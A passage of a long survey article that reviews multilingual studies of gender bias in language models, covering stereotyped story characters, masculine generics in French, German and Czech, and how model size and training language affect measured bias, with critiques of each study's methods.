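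The two findings are compatible. About 4 percent of working women in the United States are nurses, but GPT-2 gave that job to 11 percent of the women it wrote about. If it also overrepresented nurses among men by the same factor, the share of women among nurses would be correct, and a job-by-job comparison would show no problem even though far too many of the women were nurses. The Finnish test cannot detect this clustering because the researchers chose the jobs.

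### Neutral nouns and masculine job titles in German

German job titles usually show gender, so asking for the name of *der Arzt* ("the doctor", masculine) would largely give away the answer. *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, a 2025 study, avoids this by having models describe *eine Person* ("a person") or *einen Menschen* ("a human being"), which can each refer to a woman or a man.

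The study tested eight instruction-tuned models with five sets of German prompts. Two sets consist of questions, and three ask for short texts. Six of the models are open and have around 10 billion parameters. The other two, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, are commercial models whose makers have not published their sizes.

One set contains 457 prompts with a stereotype but no stated gender, such as a request to describe a fictional person who works on a construction site. Another contains six prompts without any stereotype. Each model generated at least 2,000 texts per set. To determine the gender of the person described, the researchers counted gendered words and had Mistral Nemo, one of the tested models, classify each text. They accepted a label only if both methods gave the same result. In a check of 240 texts, this approach was 95 percent accurate.

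| Model | Person fits the stereotype | Women, prompts without a stereotype | Person's gender matches the noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM | 68% | 70% | 57% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 64% | 80% |
| Sauerkraut | 64% | 29% | 56% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 63% | 93% | 53% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 63% | 28% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% | 71% | 77% |
| Occiglot | 60% | 29% | 66% |
| Uncensored model | 58% | 38% | 79% |

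In the first column, 50 percent would mean no overall preference for stereotypes. All eight models scored higher, but none by a wide margin. This score can understate stereotyping in a model that strongly favors one gender. A model that wrote only about women would score about 50 percent on an even mix of male and female stereotypes, even if it had learned those stereotypes. Claude 3 Haiku wrote about women 93 percent of the time when the prompt contained no stereotype. When it wrote about a man in response to a stereotyped prompt, the prompt contained a male stereotype 79 percent of the time.

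Four models wrote mostly about women and four mostly about men, so they did not share a male default. Instruction tuning may be one reason they differed from FinGPT, which was not instruction-tuned. The instruction-tuned versions of the English model OLMo also wrote about women more often.

The last column suggests that grammar influenced some of the models. *Person* is grammatically feminine and *Mensch* is masculine. If each noun appeared in half the prompts without a stereotype, the percentages imply that Llama 3.1 8B wrote about a woman 98 percent of the time after *Person*, but only 44 percent after *Mensch*. For the uncensored model, the figures would be 67 and 9 percent. The choice of noun could therefore reverse a researcher's conclusion about which gender a model writes about more often.

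Masculine job titles cause a further problem, because a text about *der Arzt* is not necessarily about a man. In the set comparing texts about women and men, the researchers specified that each prompt was about a particular fictional person. They still list the generic reading of masculine titles as a limitation and suspect that it made some texts about men harder to classify.

A model can give few sexist answers to direct questions and still write stereotyped descriptions. When the researchers asked the models to agree or disagree with statements about women and men, at most 7 percent of the answers in any category were sexist. A developer who relied on such questions would miss the stereotypes in the descriptions.

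In the other question set, the models had to choose between a man's and a woman's name without enough information to know the answer. All eight leaned slightly toward the stereotype, with scores from 0.03 to 0.14 on a scale from −1 to 1. The German test by Satheesh and colleagues had produced strongly negative scores with first names, and the new result supports the suspicion that something other than stereotypes caused them.

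### Names in Persian and English

Persian has no gendered pronouns, so researchers can use names much as in the Finnish test. In *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs*, Kalhor and Bahrak (2025) asked models questions such as "My friend is a teacher. What is my friend's name?" in Persian and English. Their 96 prompts covered fields of study, jobs, favorite colors and sports, and each model answered every prompt about 100 times.

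None of the four models is known to be small. QwQ has 32 billion parameters and DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion, while the makers of GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash have not published their sizes.

In both languages, the models gave almost no women's names to engineers, plumbers and carpenters, but gave mostly women's names to nurses. People who liked pink were nearly always women, and people interested in boxing or wrestling were nearly always men. For Persian prompts about engineering and technology students, Gemini produced no women's names. Kalhor and Bahrak cite a figure of about 70 percent for women's share of engineering and science graduates in Iran, and suggest that the models may reproduce Western stereotypes. Their English results give reason to doubt this explanation, because English prompts about fields of study generally produced more women's names than Persian prompts did.

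The paper's abstract states that gender disparities were greater in Persian in all four areas, but its own index does not support this. For an area with N categories, such as ten jobs, the index is

skew = (1/N) · Σ |2p − 1|

where p is the share of women's names in a category. A category scores 0 if half the names are women's and 1 if all the names belong to one gender. For three of the four models, the index was higher in English.

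The index doesn't depend on which gender is in the majority, which may explain the contradiction. Suppose women make up 30 percent of the names for both nurses and engineers in Persian, but 90 percent for nurses and 10 percent for engineers in English. The index would be 0.4 in Persian and 0.8 in English, although the Persian output contains fewer women overall. If this is what happened, representation bias was stronger in Persian and stereotyping bias was stronger in English for most of the models.

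The comparison has two other weaknesses. Kalhor and Bahrak used two programs to assign genders to names, which gave different results for about 13 percent of the Persian names but only 3.5 percent of the English ones. They checked disagreements against Iran's official name repository, but Persian names were still harder to classify. They also asked for Persian names in Persian and English names in English, so the comparison reflects differences in naming culture as well as language.

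### Traits in bedtime stories and workplace texts

A model can describe women and men differently even when the prompt states the person's gender. The best evidence for small models comes from *BIASEDTALES-ML* (Ouyang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which used Qwen 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 1B to generate about 350,000 bedtime stories in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Swahili. Each prompt came from a fictional parent and asked for a story for a six-year-old girl, boy or child of unstated gender. The parent's nationality, religion and social class also varied.

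A larger model, Qwen 3 14B, listed the adjectives that described each main character. In a check of 800 stories, about 86 percent of the extracted traits had at least partial support in the text. The researchers then compared how often each type of trait appeared in stories for boys and for girls. They used the same kind of logarithmic ratio that the German study used for single words, so a score of zero means no difference.

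In every language, both models with 8 billion parameters used more words for warmth and concern for others in stories for girls. In stories for boys, Qwen used more words for intellect, particularly in Arabic and Russian, and Llama 3.1 used more words for initiative, particularly in Japanese and Spanish. Forests and rivers were more typical of Qwen's stories for boys, and kitchens and gardens of its stories for girls. The German texts also differed by gender, with more words about football in those about men and more about fashion and painting in those about women.

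The 1-billion-parameter version of Llama scored near zero for every type of trait. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to its small vocabulary and generic plots, not to greater fairness. This is plausible, since a model that makes nearly every hero kind and brave has few ways to treat girls and boys differently. The Swahili results are less reliable than the others because only 49 percent of the stories requested in Swahili were in that language. The researchers excluded the rest.

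Kumar, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi*, instructed six models to take the role of a worker in India and produce the kinds of text people write at work, such as a teacher's lesson plan. The prompts covered 50 occupations, half stereotypically male and half stereotypically female. Some prompts specified a woman or a man, some added a personality and others did neither. The models wrote 23,400 texts in all. Two of the models are small, Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters and Falcon Mamba with 7 billion. The other four are GPT-5 nano, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek R1 and Mixtral 8x7B.

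To score the texts, the researchers used a program that computes vectors for whole sentences, and compared these much as Garg and colleagues compared word vectors. They averaged the vectors of sentences with words such as *decisive* to get a male vector, and those of sentences with words such as *empathetic* to get a female one. A sentence has a positive score if its vector is closer to the male vector than to the female one. Each text gets the score of its most strongly biased sentence.

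When no personality was specified, the texts generally leaned toward the male words. Five of the six models leaned further that way in Hindi than in English. Gemma and Falcon Mamba leaned less toward male words than the larger models. Kumar and colleagues suggest that Hindi grammar and Indian culture strengthen the stereotypes.

The difference between the languages may come partly from the measurement. Hindi verbs and adjectives often show gender, so masculine endings could bring a sentence closer to the male vector even if its content is neutral. The program may also place Hindi sentences slightly closer to that vector for unrelated reasons. Kumar and colleagues had three people choose the more stereotyped of two texts, but both texts were always in the same language. Their judgments therefore support comparisons within each language, but not the conclusion that the Hindi texts were more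 stereotyped than the English ones.

### Stereotypes in ten languages

The broadest study, *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026), covers 23 models and ten languages: English, French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Dutch, Ukrainian, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese. Each prompt fixed one characteristic of the main character, such as being a woman or working in agriculture, and one situation, such as going to a party. The models chose everything else and wrote about 650,000 stories of roughly 200 words each. Three models, two of which were among the 23 tested, then extracted up to 19 characteristics of each main character, including gender and profession.

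The researchers recorded an association when two characteristics appeared together at least twice as often as chance would predict and the difference was statistically significant. They then asked 247 people in the United Kingdom which associations reinforced harmful stereotypes.

One harmful association linked women with administrative support jobs. It appeared in only three of the 23 models (Qwen 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Grok 4) when the researchers combined all languages, but in all ten languages when they analyzed each one separately. Every model linked non-binary characters with the arts and creative industries.

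Few models linked women to administrative jobs, but this is weak evidence that the others treat women and men alike, because the threshold of twice the expected rate is high. The prompts about gender were divided equally among men, women and non-binary people, so women would need to hold about two thirds of all the administrative jobs in these stories to reach it.

A link from a job to men is even harder to detect. If 55 percent of all main characters were men, a job held only by men would have about 1.8 times the expected share of men (1/0.55), which would not count as an association. The Finnish comparison, by contrast, clearly shows that house builders are almost always men.

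The models also rated the associations, and on average they rated those involving gender 0.12 points more harmful on a five-point scale than the British participants did. A model can therefore produce a gender stereotype even if it rates that stereotype as harmful.

Le Jeune and colleagues found no detectable effect of model size, but the smallest model they tested whose name gives a size has 27 billion parameters, so their result provides little evidence about models with 1 or 7 billion. None of these studies includes LLäMmlein, Aitana or Salamandra. The name test covered only the largest FinGPT model, but researchers could easily repeat it on the six smaller ones. For German or Valencian, they would need a different prompt, because the job title would often reveal the person's gender before the model generated a name.

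## Characters in generated stories and the masculine as default

In French and German, a masculine noun for a person, such as a job title, can refer to a man or to people of any gender. In French, *cet étudiant* ("this student") refers to one particular man. But *les étudiants ont participé à l'atelier* ("the students took part in the workshop") can describe a mixed group, and *un athlète doit s'entraîner régulièrement* ("an athlete has to train regularly") applies to anyone who does sports. This wider use is called the masculine generic. English has remnants of it, such as "policemen" for officers of both sexes.

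Masculine generics make it hard to count the women in a generated text, as masculine plurals did in the counts of Spanish training text. It is also unclear whether a model that uses masculine generics is biased or just writing ordinary French. This depends partly on whom readers think of when they see them.

### Whom readers think of

Gygax, Gabriel and colleagues (2008), in *Generically intended, but specifically interpreted*, showed people pairs of sentences in French, German or English. The first sentence introduced a group, such as spies, and the second revealed the gender of some members, for instance with "one of the women". English readers relied on stereotypes about the group, while French and German readers relied on the masculine form of the noun. According to a British Psychological Society summary, the French and German readers took longer to accept a continuation about women,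 even when the group members were beauticians.

Brohmer, Hofer and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger experiment, reported in *Effects of the Generic Masculine and Its Alternatives in Germanophone Countries*. They asked 2,697 German speakers to name up to three celebrities in each of six categories, such as politicians and singers. Each participant saw one of five wordings: the masculine generic, a neutral wording, or one of three inclusive forms. The inclusive forms were a pair like *Politikerinnen und Politiker* ("female and male politicians"), a single word with a capital I (*PolitikerInnen*), and the same word with an asterisk before the ending. People named more women after the inclusive forms. This confirmed the result of a 2001 experiment, whose estimate of the effect was very uncertain because it had only 90 participants.

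The inclusive forms also led people to think of more women than the neutral wording did, so it is unclear whether masculine forms make people less likely to think of women or inclusive forms make them more likely to.

Wording that leads readers to picture more women does not always make their estimates more accurate. In *How Fair is Gender-Fair Language?*, French participants who read about a professional gathering estimated that more women attended when the text used gender-fair forms rather than masculine ones. Compared with people's beliefs about the real proportions, the gender-fair forms removed a male bias for neutral professions and reduced it for typically female ones, but led participants to overestimate the number of women in typically male ones.

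Most of the other evidence also indicates that masculine forms favor men. *A Systematic Review of the Effects of Gender-Fair Language in German* covers 38 studies and concludes that gender-fair alternatives make readers more likely to think of women and non-binary people. *Are Second Person Masculine Generics Easier to Process for Men*, a study of Polish, reports that most experiments found masculine forms evoke male imagery, but lists two that found no effect.

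### Masculine generics in French answers

*Man Made Language Models?* (Doyen and Todirascu, 2025) measures how often chat models use masculine generics when answering everyday French questions. The study appeared first as a preprint and then, in October 2026, at EMNLP, a language technology conference. Two of the six models, Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B, are small. Mistral Small 3 has 24 billion parameters, and the other three are commercial models.

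The researchers took their prompts from four public collections of questions and answers. They removed prompts that seemed to be about a specific person, such as those with a name or the word *qui* ("who"). They gave the models 10,000 prompts without a masculine noun for people, such as "Can goldfish survive in mint syrup?", and 4,556 prompts with one, such as a question about how to become a *sauveteur* ("lifeguard").

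To find masculine generics in the answers, Doyen and Todirascu compiled a list of 16,652 French nouns for people. They treated a noun as a possible masculine generic only if it was masculine and had a different feminine form. Because some nouns have several meanings (*facteur* can be a mail carrier or a factor), they used GPT-4o mini to classify whether each noun referred to a person in its context. Its labels closely matched those that two people gave 2,013 nouns by hand. They also removed answers that seemed to be about specific men.

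| Source of the answers | Prompts without a masculine noun: all answers | Prompts without a masculine noun: answers that mention people | Prompts with a masculine noun: all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 27% | 72% | 72% |
| Ministral 8B | 27% | 76% | 80% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 28% | 72% | 85% |
| GPT-4o mini | 30% | 74% | 81% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 27% | 69% | 79% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 28% | 76% | 75% |
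| People, Open Assistant | 23% | 74% | not tested |
| People, Wikipedia help forum | 31% | 73% | not tested |

The percentages show how many answers contained at least one masculine generic. Across the six models, the average was 27.57 percent for prompts without a masculine noun and 78.55 percent for prompts with one. The first average is lower mostly because many answers didn't mention people, as expected for a question about goldfish. Answers that did mention people usually contained a masculine generic.

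Doyen and Todirascu conclude that masculine wording in a prompt makes masculine generics much more common in the answer. This is plausible, but the prompts with masculine wording ask different questions from the prompts without it. A question about lifeguards leads to an answer about lifeguards however the user phrases it, so part of the increase comes from the topic. A stricter test would ask the same question with and without the masculine noun.

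The models did not clearly use more masculine generics than French writers. Masculine generics made up 54 to 59 percent of the models' nouns for people in the first set of prompts, compared with 61 and 65 percent in the two human collections. The comparison is rough because about 93 percent of the models' prompts came from two other collections, which consist of translated or AI-generated text. The filter for specific men also removed 28 to 66 percent of answers, depending on the model, so the figures for different models are based on partly different prompts.

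Some of the counted words are debatable. *Homme* ("man") is among the fifteen most frequent nouns on the list, although it often refers to actual men. *Parent* is there too, and few readers would take it to mean only fathers.

Between 9 and 13 percent of answers in the first set contained a neutral noun, mainly *personne* ("person"), as an alternative to the masculine. Fewer than 1 percent contained an inclusive form such as *il ou elle* ("he or she"). Llama 3 8B used inclusive forms most often, usually by adding the feminine ending in parentheses, as in *vendeur(euse)* ("seller"). It sometimes formed these incorrectly or applied them to words for things.

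### One German prompt in three versions

A German study comes closer to the stricter test. In *Tackling the Generic Masculine*, Schmidt and Hess (2026) wrote three prompts for each of 50 situations, one with a masculine word for the person, one with a feminine word and one with a neutral word. In English, the three prompts could be about the daily tasks of an actor, an actress and a performer. The situations cover work, professional roles, personal characteristics, everyday life and prompts that assign the model a role, such as a student.

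Mistral 7B, a small model, answered all 150 prompts. The larger Llama 3.3 70B then labeled each answer as masculine, feminine, neutral or mixed. *Lehrer* ("teacher") is masculine, *Lehrerin* is feminine, *Lehrkraft* ("teaching staff member") is neutral, and a pair that names both genders is mixed. The neutrality score is the share of answers that use neutral or inclusive forms. A separate score measures how often the answer's gender matches the prompt's.

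Mistral's neutrality score was 12 percent. A model that always copied the form in the prompt would score 33 percent, since a third of the prompts are neutral. Twelve percent of 150 answers is 18, so at least 32 of the 50 neutral prompts must have led to a masculine or feminine text. Schmidt and Hess report that masculine generics were especially common, but they do not break the labels down by prompt version, so it is unclear how often the model turned a neutral word into a masculine one.

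Schmidt and Hess then added a system prompt, an instruction that the model receives before every request. They instructed the model to avoid masculine generics and to prefer nouns such as *Mitarbeitende* ("employees"), whose plural is the same for women and men. The neutrality score rose to 42 percent. The share of answers that matched the gender of the prompt fell from 47 to 24 percent. This drop is expected, because a neutral answer to a question about an actress does not match the gender of the prompt.

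When the larger model repeated the task, 99 percent of the labels stayed the same, but this does not show that they were right. Schmidt and Hess checked the answers for plausibility but give no error rate. Each text also has only one label, which cannot show, for example, that the text contains one *Lehrer* and ten *Lehrkräfte*.

### Counting words in Czech and Slovenian stories

Unlike answers to factual questions, stories require the writer to invent people. Derner and Batistič (2025), in *Gender Representation Bias Analysis in LLM-Generated Czech and Slovenian Texts*, had models write stories in two Slavic languages. All 100 prompts in each language asked for a short story with a particular setting, such as a call center, a wedding or an operating room, and none mentioned a character. Some settings may suggest a gender, but the researchers tried to make the prompts neutral overall.

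A second model analyzed the stories to count references to women and men, using an adapted version of Derner and colleagues' method for Spanish training text. This version also counts adjectives and verbs that show a person's gender, as many do in Czech and Slovenian.

In the paper's Czech example, a woman named Petra answers the phone and hears a young man's voice. The name *Petra* and the verbs *nadechla* ("took a breath") and *zvedla* ("picked up") are feminine. The verb *ozval* ("spoke"), the adjective *mladý* ("young") and the noun *muž* ("man") are masculine. That makes three feminine and three masculine words for one woman and one man. Unlike the Spanish count, the Czech count leaves out general words such as *osoba* ("person"), so their grammatical gender cannot distort it.

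Derner and Batistič tested five models for this task on sentences they had labeled by hand, 86 in Czech and 101 in Slovenian. They chose GPT-4.1 for Czech, with an F-score of 83 percent, and a version of GPT-4o for Slovenian, with 79 percent. The test sentences came from stories written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is more capable than a model with 1 or 2 billion parameters, so the counting may be less accurate on the smaller model's clumsier prose.

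| Model | Parameters | Czech, male to female | Slovenian, male to female |
|---|---|---|---|
| GaMS-1B | 1 billion | not tested | 1.71 : 1 |
| EuroLLM | 1.7 billion | 3.01 : 1 | not tested |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 5.11 : 1 | 2.22 : 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 2.77 : 1 | 1.75 : 1 |
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 1.02 : 1 | 0.88 : 1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 17 billion active | 1.80 : 1 | 1.97 : 1 |
| GPT-4o mini | not published | 1.24 : 1 | 1.03 : 1 |

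All four small models wrote more masculine than feminine words. Only Gemma 2 and GPT-4o mini came close to an even split.

The thousands of counted words make these ratios look more precise than they are. A story about one woman repeats feminine verbs and adjectives, so its words are not independent. If each story were mostly about one person, 100 stories would resemble 100 coin tosses, and chance alone could produce any ratio from about 0.7:1 to 1.5:1. By this rough standard, Gemma 2 and GPT-4o mini show no clear preference in either language, while the other models favor men.

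Four of the five models tested in both languages had a higher ratio in Czech, and the difference was by far the largest for Mistral. Derner and Batistič suggest that masculine generics are more widespread in Czech, or that the ratios reflect differences in gender equality between the two countries. The measurement may also contribute to the difference, since a different model did the counting in each language.

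English allows a writer to leave a character's gender open. UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026) reports on a University of Washington test of six leading models. Across 23,800 story completions about talking animals, 57 percent of the characters were neutral or ungendered, 41 percent were male and 2 percent were female.

### Asking about a role and writing about it

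Asking a model who usually does a job is much easier than having it write hundreds of stories. Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*. They first asked 695 people in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States who most often fills each of 22 roles, including jobs such as engineer and cook and household tasks such as grocery shopping.

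The researchers then put the same question to eight models. Four have 8 billion parameters, and the others are larger or of unpublished size. In separate requests that never mentioned gender, the models wrote material for videos, podcasts, films and images, such as a script about "an American person working as a medical doctor". GPT-4o mini identified the main character's gender.

The models' direct answers largely matched those of the people surveyed, with an average correlation of 0.81 for the five general-purpose models. When the models wrote stories, the correlation fell by about 0.23 on average across all eight, and the characters were more often men. Across the 22 roles, the five general-purpose models averaged 44 percent male in their direct answers and 66 percent in their stories. Kazemi and colleagues compare this with film and television, where about 75 percent of characters are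 male.

The results varied greatly by language:

| Country and language | Male share, direct questions | Male share, writing |
|---|---|---|
| India, Hindi | 50.5% | 84.4% |
| Nigeria, Yoruba | 39.1% | 71.9% |
| Kenya, Swahili | 46.6% | 62.4% |
| Nigeria, Hausa | 40.8% | 50.3% |
| United States, English | 41.1% | 51.3% |
| India, English | 46.6% | 51.3% |
| Kenya, English | 44.9% | 51.3% |
| Nigeria, English | 43.0% | 51.3% |

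These percentages are approximate because the researchers assumed that "most often men" means 75 percent male and counted a text without a clear male or female main character as half male. The English figures for writing are identical across countries, which would be unlikely if each country had been counted separately.

The large gaps in the table also call for caution because they combine a change of task with a change of language. In the local-language tests, the printed direct questions were mostly in English, with only the name of the role in Hindi, Yoruba, Swahili or Hausa, while the writing requests were entirely in the local language. In the English tests, where only the task changed, the gap was 10 points or less, and it was statistically clear only for the United States.

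The translations also differ in grammar. The printed Hindi request uses *vyakti* ("person"), a grammatically masculine noun, with a masculine verb form, which may make a model more likely to write about a man. The printed Hausa request is about several Nigerians working as doctors. If other Hausa requests were also plural, many of the resulting texts would have had no single main character, which could explain why the Hausa result is so close to 50 percent.

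Yoruba and Swahili pronouns don't show gender, so a masculine default in the grammar cannot explain those results. But the people who checked GPT-4o mini's labels read English translations, and a translator has to choose "he" or "she" where the original has neither. The checkers could therefore have failed to notice when a character was male only in the translation.

Despite these reservations, Hindi texts had far more male characters than English texts about the same roles. An English questionnaire about India would not have revealed this difference.

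### Why a direct question can miss the bias

A model may correctly answer that men fill a role somewhat more often than women and still write about a man in nearly every script, because each script involves choosing one person rather than describing a general pattern. Kazemi and colleagues generated the scripts at a temperature of 0.3, which strengthens any preference the model has. For example, this setting raises a 60 percent probability of a male character to about 79 percent.

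This cannot be the whole explanation, because many roles switched from one majority gender to the other or lost a clear female majority. For playing with children, the models' direct answers implied a male share of about 17 percent, but the share in their writing was 63 percent. For grocery shopping, it rose from 11 to 50 percent. Seven roles became less male, including legislators, who fell from 86 to about 67 percent male. Cooks had the largest shift toward men, but the Yoruba translation of that role confused cooks with police officers.

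Kazemi and colleagues suspect that the models learned to write characters from film scripts and similar text, where men are more common than in real life. If so, a request for a script would draw on different patterns than a question about society. UlizaLlama3, an 8-billion-parameter Swahili model, offers some support for this. It had been trained further on conversations that mostly involved pregnant women and new mothers, and it was the only model that wrote about women more often than its direct answers implied, though the difference was barely distinguishable from chance. The two general-purpose Llama models with 8 billion parameters shifted furthest toward men, by about 26 percentage points each.

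Instruction tuning may widen the gap. Developers can train a model to respond carefully when a user asks about women and men, but a request for a short video about a doctor doesn't mention gender and may not trigger the same caution. This would fit the earlier German results, in which models rarely agreed with sexist statements but still wrote stereotyped descriptions.

### Bias or ordinary grammar

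Some linguists reject the idea that masculine generics are biased, including three whose views appear in Worldcrunch's *A Cold German Takedown of Gender Inclusive Language*. Gisela Zifonun argues that the usual experiments cannot show whether people generally associate the form with biological sex. Ewa Trutkowski objects that no study has examined how a word's associations change from sentence to sentence. Franz Rainer thinks the male bias is usually small. In ordinary text, the surrounding sentences often make clear that a group includes women.

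The French results also support this side, since people used masculine generics about as often as the models did. A model that repeats the word *sauveteur* when answering a question about becoming one is following the question's wording and a common rule of French, not expressing a belief about lifeguards' gender.

Critics of masculine generics can reply that a correct form may still make readers think of men. The German naming experiment found this effect across twelve laboratories, although its participants saw isolated category names rather than whole texts. Masculine forms may also affect more than what people picture. Brohmer and colleagues cite a study in which primary school girls were less interested in typically male jobs when the description used only the masculine form. A chat model writes for so many people that even a small effect on each reader could matter.

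The experiments are good evidence that masculine generics are not fully neutral, but weaker evidence for counting each one as a man, as Derner and Batistič do. In one of their Czech examples, a woman watches the other participants in an art course. The word for the participants, *účastníky*, is a masculine plural, so it adds one male reference even if most of them are women. Derner and Batistič acknowledge that this may inflate the male counts but defend it because they want to measure how readers perceive a text. But if readers' bias toward men is modest, such a plural should count for less than *muž* ("man").

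Whether generic masculine words are counted could change the conclusions about some models. Derner and Batistič do not report how many of the masculine words are generic. If a third of them were, excluding them would lower Mistral's Czech ratio from 5.1:1 to 3.4:1, which is still strongly male. Gemma's would fall from 1.02:1 to 0.68:1, so a model that seemed balanced would turn out to write mostly about women. The true share is probably lower than a third, since most verbs and adjectives in a story describe individual characters.

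The dispute affects the meaning of Doyen and Todirascu's result more than its size. Their percentages count masculine generics, so someone who considers the form neutral can accept the figures as a description of French style and deny that they measure bias. Kazemi and colleagues' results depend less on the dispute because they concern the gender of one main character, such as a male doctor in a script, rather than generic forms such as *les étudiants*.

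## How size, language mix and grammar affect bias

Larger models usually differ from smaller ones in more than size, and have often been trained on more text in a different mix of languages. In the Czech stories, Mistral favored men far more than the larger Gemma 2 did, but those two models also differ in other ways. To isolate the effect of size, amount of text, language mix or grammar, researchers have to compare models that are otherwise alike.

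### Larger models, higher scores

The clearest evidence that stereotyping grows with size comes from EuroGEST, the test that compares the probabilities of masculine and feminine versions of a sentence. Rowe and colleagues ran it on five models from the Qwen 2.5 series, which differ mainly in size, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Averaged over 30 languages, 13 of the 16 stereotypes grew stronger with size. The exceptions were the three that were neutral or reversed in most languages, such as the idea that women are weak.

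The overall stereotype rate also rose with model size in EuroLLM, Salamandra and Llama 3, the other families that Rowe and colleagues tested in several sizes. Even the smallest models scored above 1, the value for a model that treats male and female stereotypes alike.

In Spanish and Catalan question-answering tests, Ruiz-Fernández and colleagues also found that bias scores generally rose with model size, most clearly in models without instruction tuning. These scores are averages over ten topics, not just gender. Among the instruction-tuned models, Salamandra 7B was the most accurate when the text contained the answer and had the highest bias score when it did not. The researchers ask whether social biases can be separated at all from knowledge of a language and the world.

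### Why a weak model can look fair

A model can only apply a stereotype to a sentence it can interpret, so a weak model can appear less biased than a strong one that has learned the same stereotypes. Suppose a model that knows Slovak well has an average masculine rate of 0.56 for sentences with male stereotypes and 0.48 for those with female ones. Its stereotype rate is 0.56/0.48, or 1.17. A weaker model has learned the same stereotypes but recognizes them in only a quarter of the sentences, and it uses a default rate of 0.52 for the rest. Its averages are 0.53 and 0.51, which give a stereotype rate of 1.04.

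The design of a question-answering test can produce the same illusion. The researchers calculated the probability of 11 possible answers to each Spanish question. Two answers named a person or group, and the other nine were ways of saying "unknown". A model that chose at random would be right on 82 percent of the unclear questions and 9 percent of the clear ones, and its bias score on the unclear questions could not exceed 0.18. The smallest models without instruction tuning showed a milder form of this pattern, doing best on unclear questions and worst on clear ones.

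In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) measured how strongly ability and bias correlate in English language models. BabyLMs are models trained on at most about 100 million words, roughly what a 13-year-old has heard. The ability score averages three tests of grammar and basic knowledge of the world. The bias score averages two tests that count how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to its opposite. The two scores had a correlation of 0.83 across nine BabyLMs and 0.75 across 16 standard models.

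These figures are rough because they come from so few models. For the BabyLMs, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.96. The bias score also covers ethnicity, religion and other topics besides gender. The tests themselves produce part of the correlation, because a model that had learned no English would choose between sentences at random and score about 50 percent on every test, which is a failing score for ability but a perfect score for bias.

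However, bias does not always change with ability. One BabyLM acquired its bias early in training, which then leveled off while its performance kept improving. In the Spanish tests, the larger instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models were better at answering "unknown" to unclear questions than at answering clear ones. Developers should therefore report an ability score with every bias score.

### When size makes little difference

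In *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models* (2024), Ali, Panda and colleagues separated the effects of model size and training text more strictly. They trained English versions of BERT in four sizes, from 11 to 110 million parameters, on Wikipedia, on web pages from Common Crawl, or on both. For each choice of text, all four sizes trained on the same data in the same order for 8,000 steps. They then measured how strongly the models associated 28 occupations with "he" or "she".

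The association grew slightly with size in the models trained on Wikipedia, but seemed to shrink in those trained on web pages. Models trained on the mixture showed no consistent trend. Wikipedia linked "professor" to masculine pronouns and "model" to feminine ones significantly more often than the web text did, so larger models may have learned more of the associations in their training text. These models are far smaller than the ones in EuroGEST, and the trends are slight enough that repeating the training might change them. Still, the experiment is good evidence that the effect of size depends on the training text.

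Other exceptions are harder to interpret. *Quantifying Gender Bias Towards Politicians in Cross-Lingual Language Models* (2021) examined the adjectives and verbs that gap-filling models produced next to politicians' names in seven languages. The language and the model's design affected how positive or negative these words were, but size had no significant effect. However, the multilingual models came in only two sizes, and measuring how positive or negative words are can miss stereotypes expressed in positive words, such as calling women beautiful. In *Bias Attribution in Filipino Language Models* (2025), the most biased of four models had 3 billion parameters rather than 7 billion. But the four models differed in type and in the languages of their training text, so this result shows little about size.

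Whether a larger model appears more biased can depend on the measure. *Fewer Errors, but More Stereotypes?* (2022) found that larger English models made fewer mistakes about gender, but that a greater share of their mistakes followed stereotypes. For example, if a small model makes 100 such mistakes, 60 of them stereotyped, and a large one makes 50, 40 of them stereotyped, the large model makes fewer stereotyped mistakes, but they are a larger share of its total (80% versus 60%).

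### How much text a model has in a language

Rowe and colleagues also found that models generally had higher stereotype rates in the languages they officially support. Model families with broad European coverage, such as EuroLLM and Salamandra, had higher average rates than Qwen and Llama. The researchers explain this the same way they explain the effect of size: a model that is better at a language also picks up more of its stereotypes.

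This is plausible, but official support is only a rough measure of the amount of training text. Google Translate also tends to handle the languages that few models support less well, and poorly translated test sentences would weaken any stereotype. Between 1,120 and 3,360 sentences per language were left after quality checks, so the models were not tested on the same sentences in every language. A better test would train one model several times with different amounts of text in a language such as Irish, and use the same Irish test sentences each time.

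Similarly, Gamboa and Lee (2024), in *Filipino Benchmarks for Measuring Sexist and Homophobic Bias in Multilingual Language Models*, used 7,074 sentence pairs adapted to the Philippines and found that the bias multilingual models showed in Filipino depended partly on how much Filipino text they had processed. This study, too, compared existing models, which differ in other ways.

Large models can still stereotype strongly in languages they support less well. *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (2026) used a personality questionnaire to measure how much more emotional models made women seem than men. When models built mainly for English received prompts in other languages, the difference was two to five times as large as among people. The largest difference was 2.04 standard deviations, for Claude in Korean. A large commercial model understands Korean well enough to express a stereotype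 even if English dominates its training, but a small model trained on little Korean text may not.

Developers working on a small language often continue training an existing model on local text, as GPLSI did for Valencian. *BasqBBQ* (Saralegi and Zulaika, 2025) tested models adapted to Basque in this way and found that the adaptation had a limited impact on bias compared with English. Training on local text may therefore leave most of the original model's bias in place.

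### One language or five

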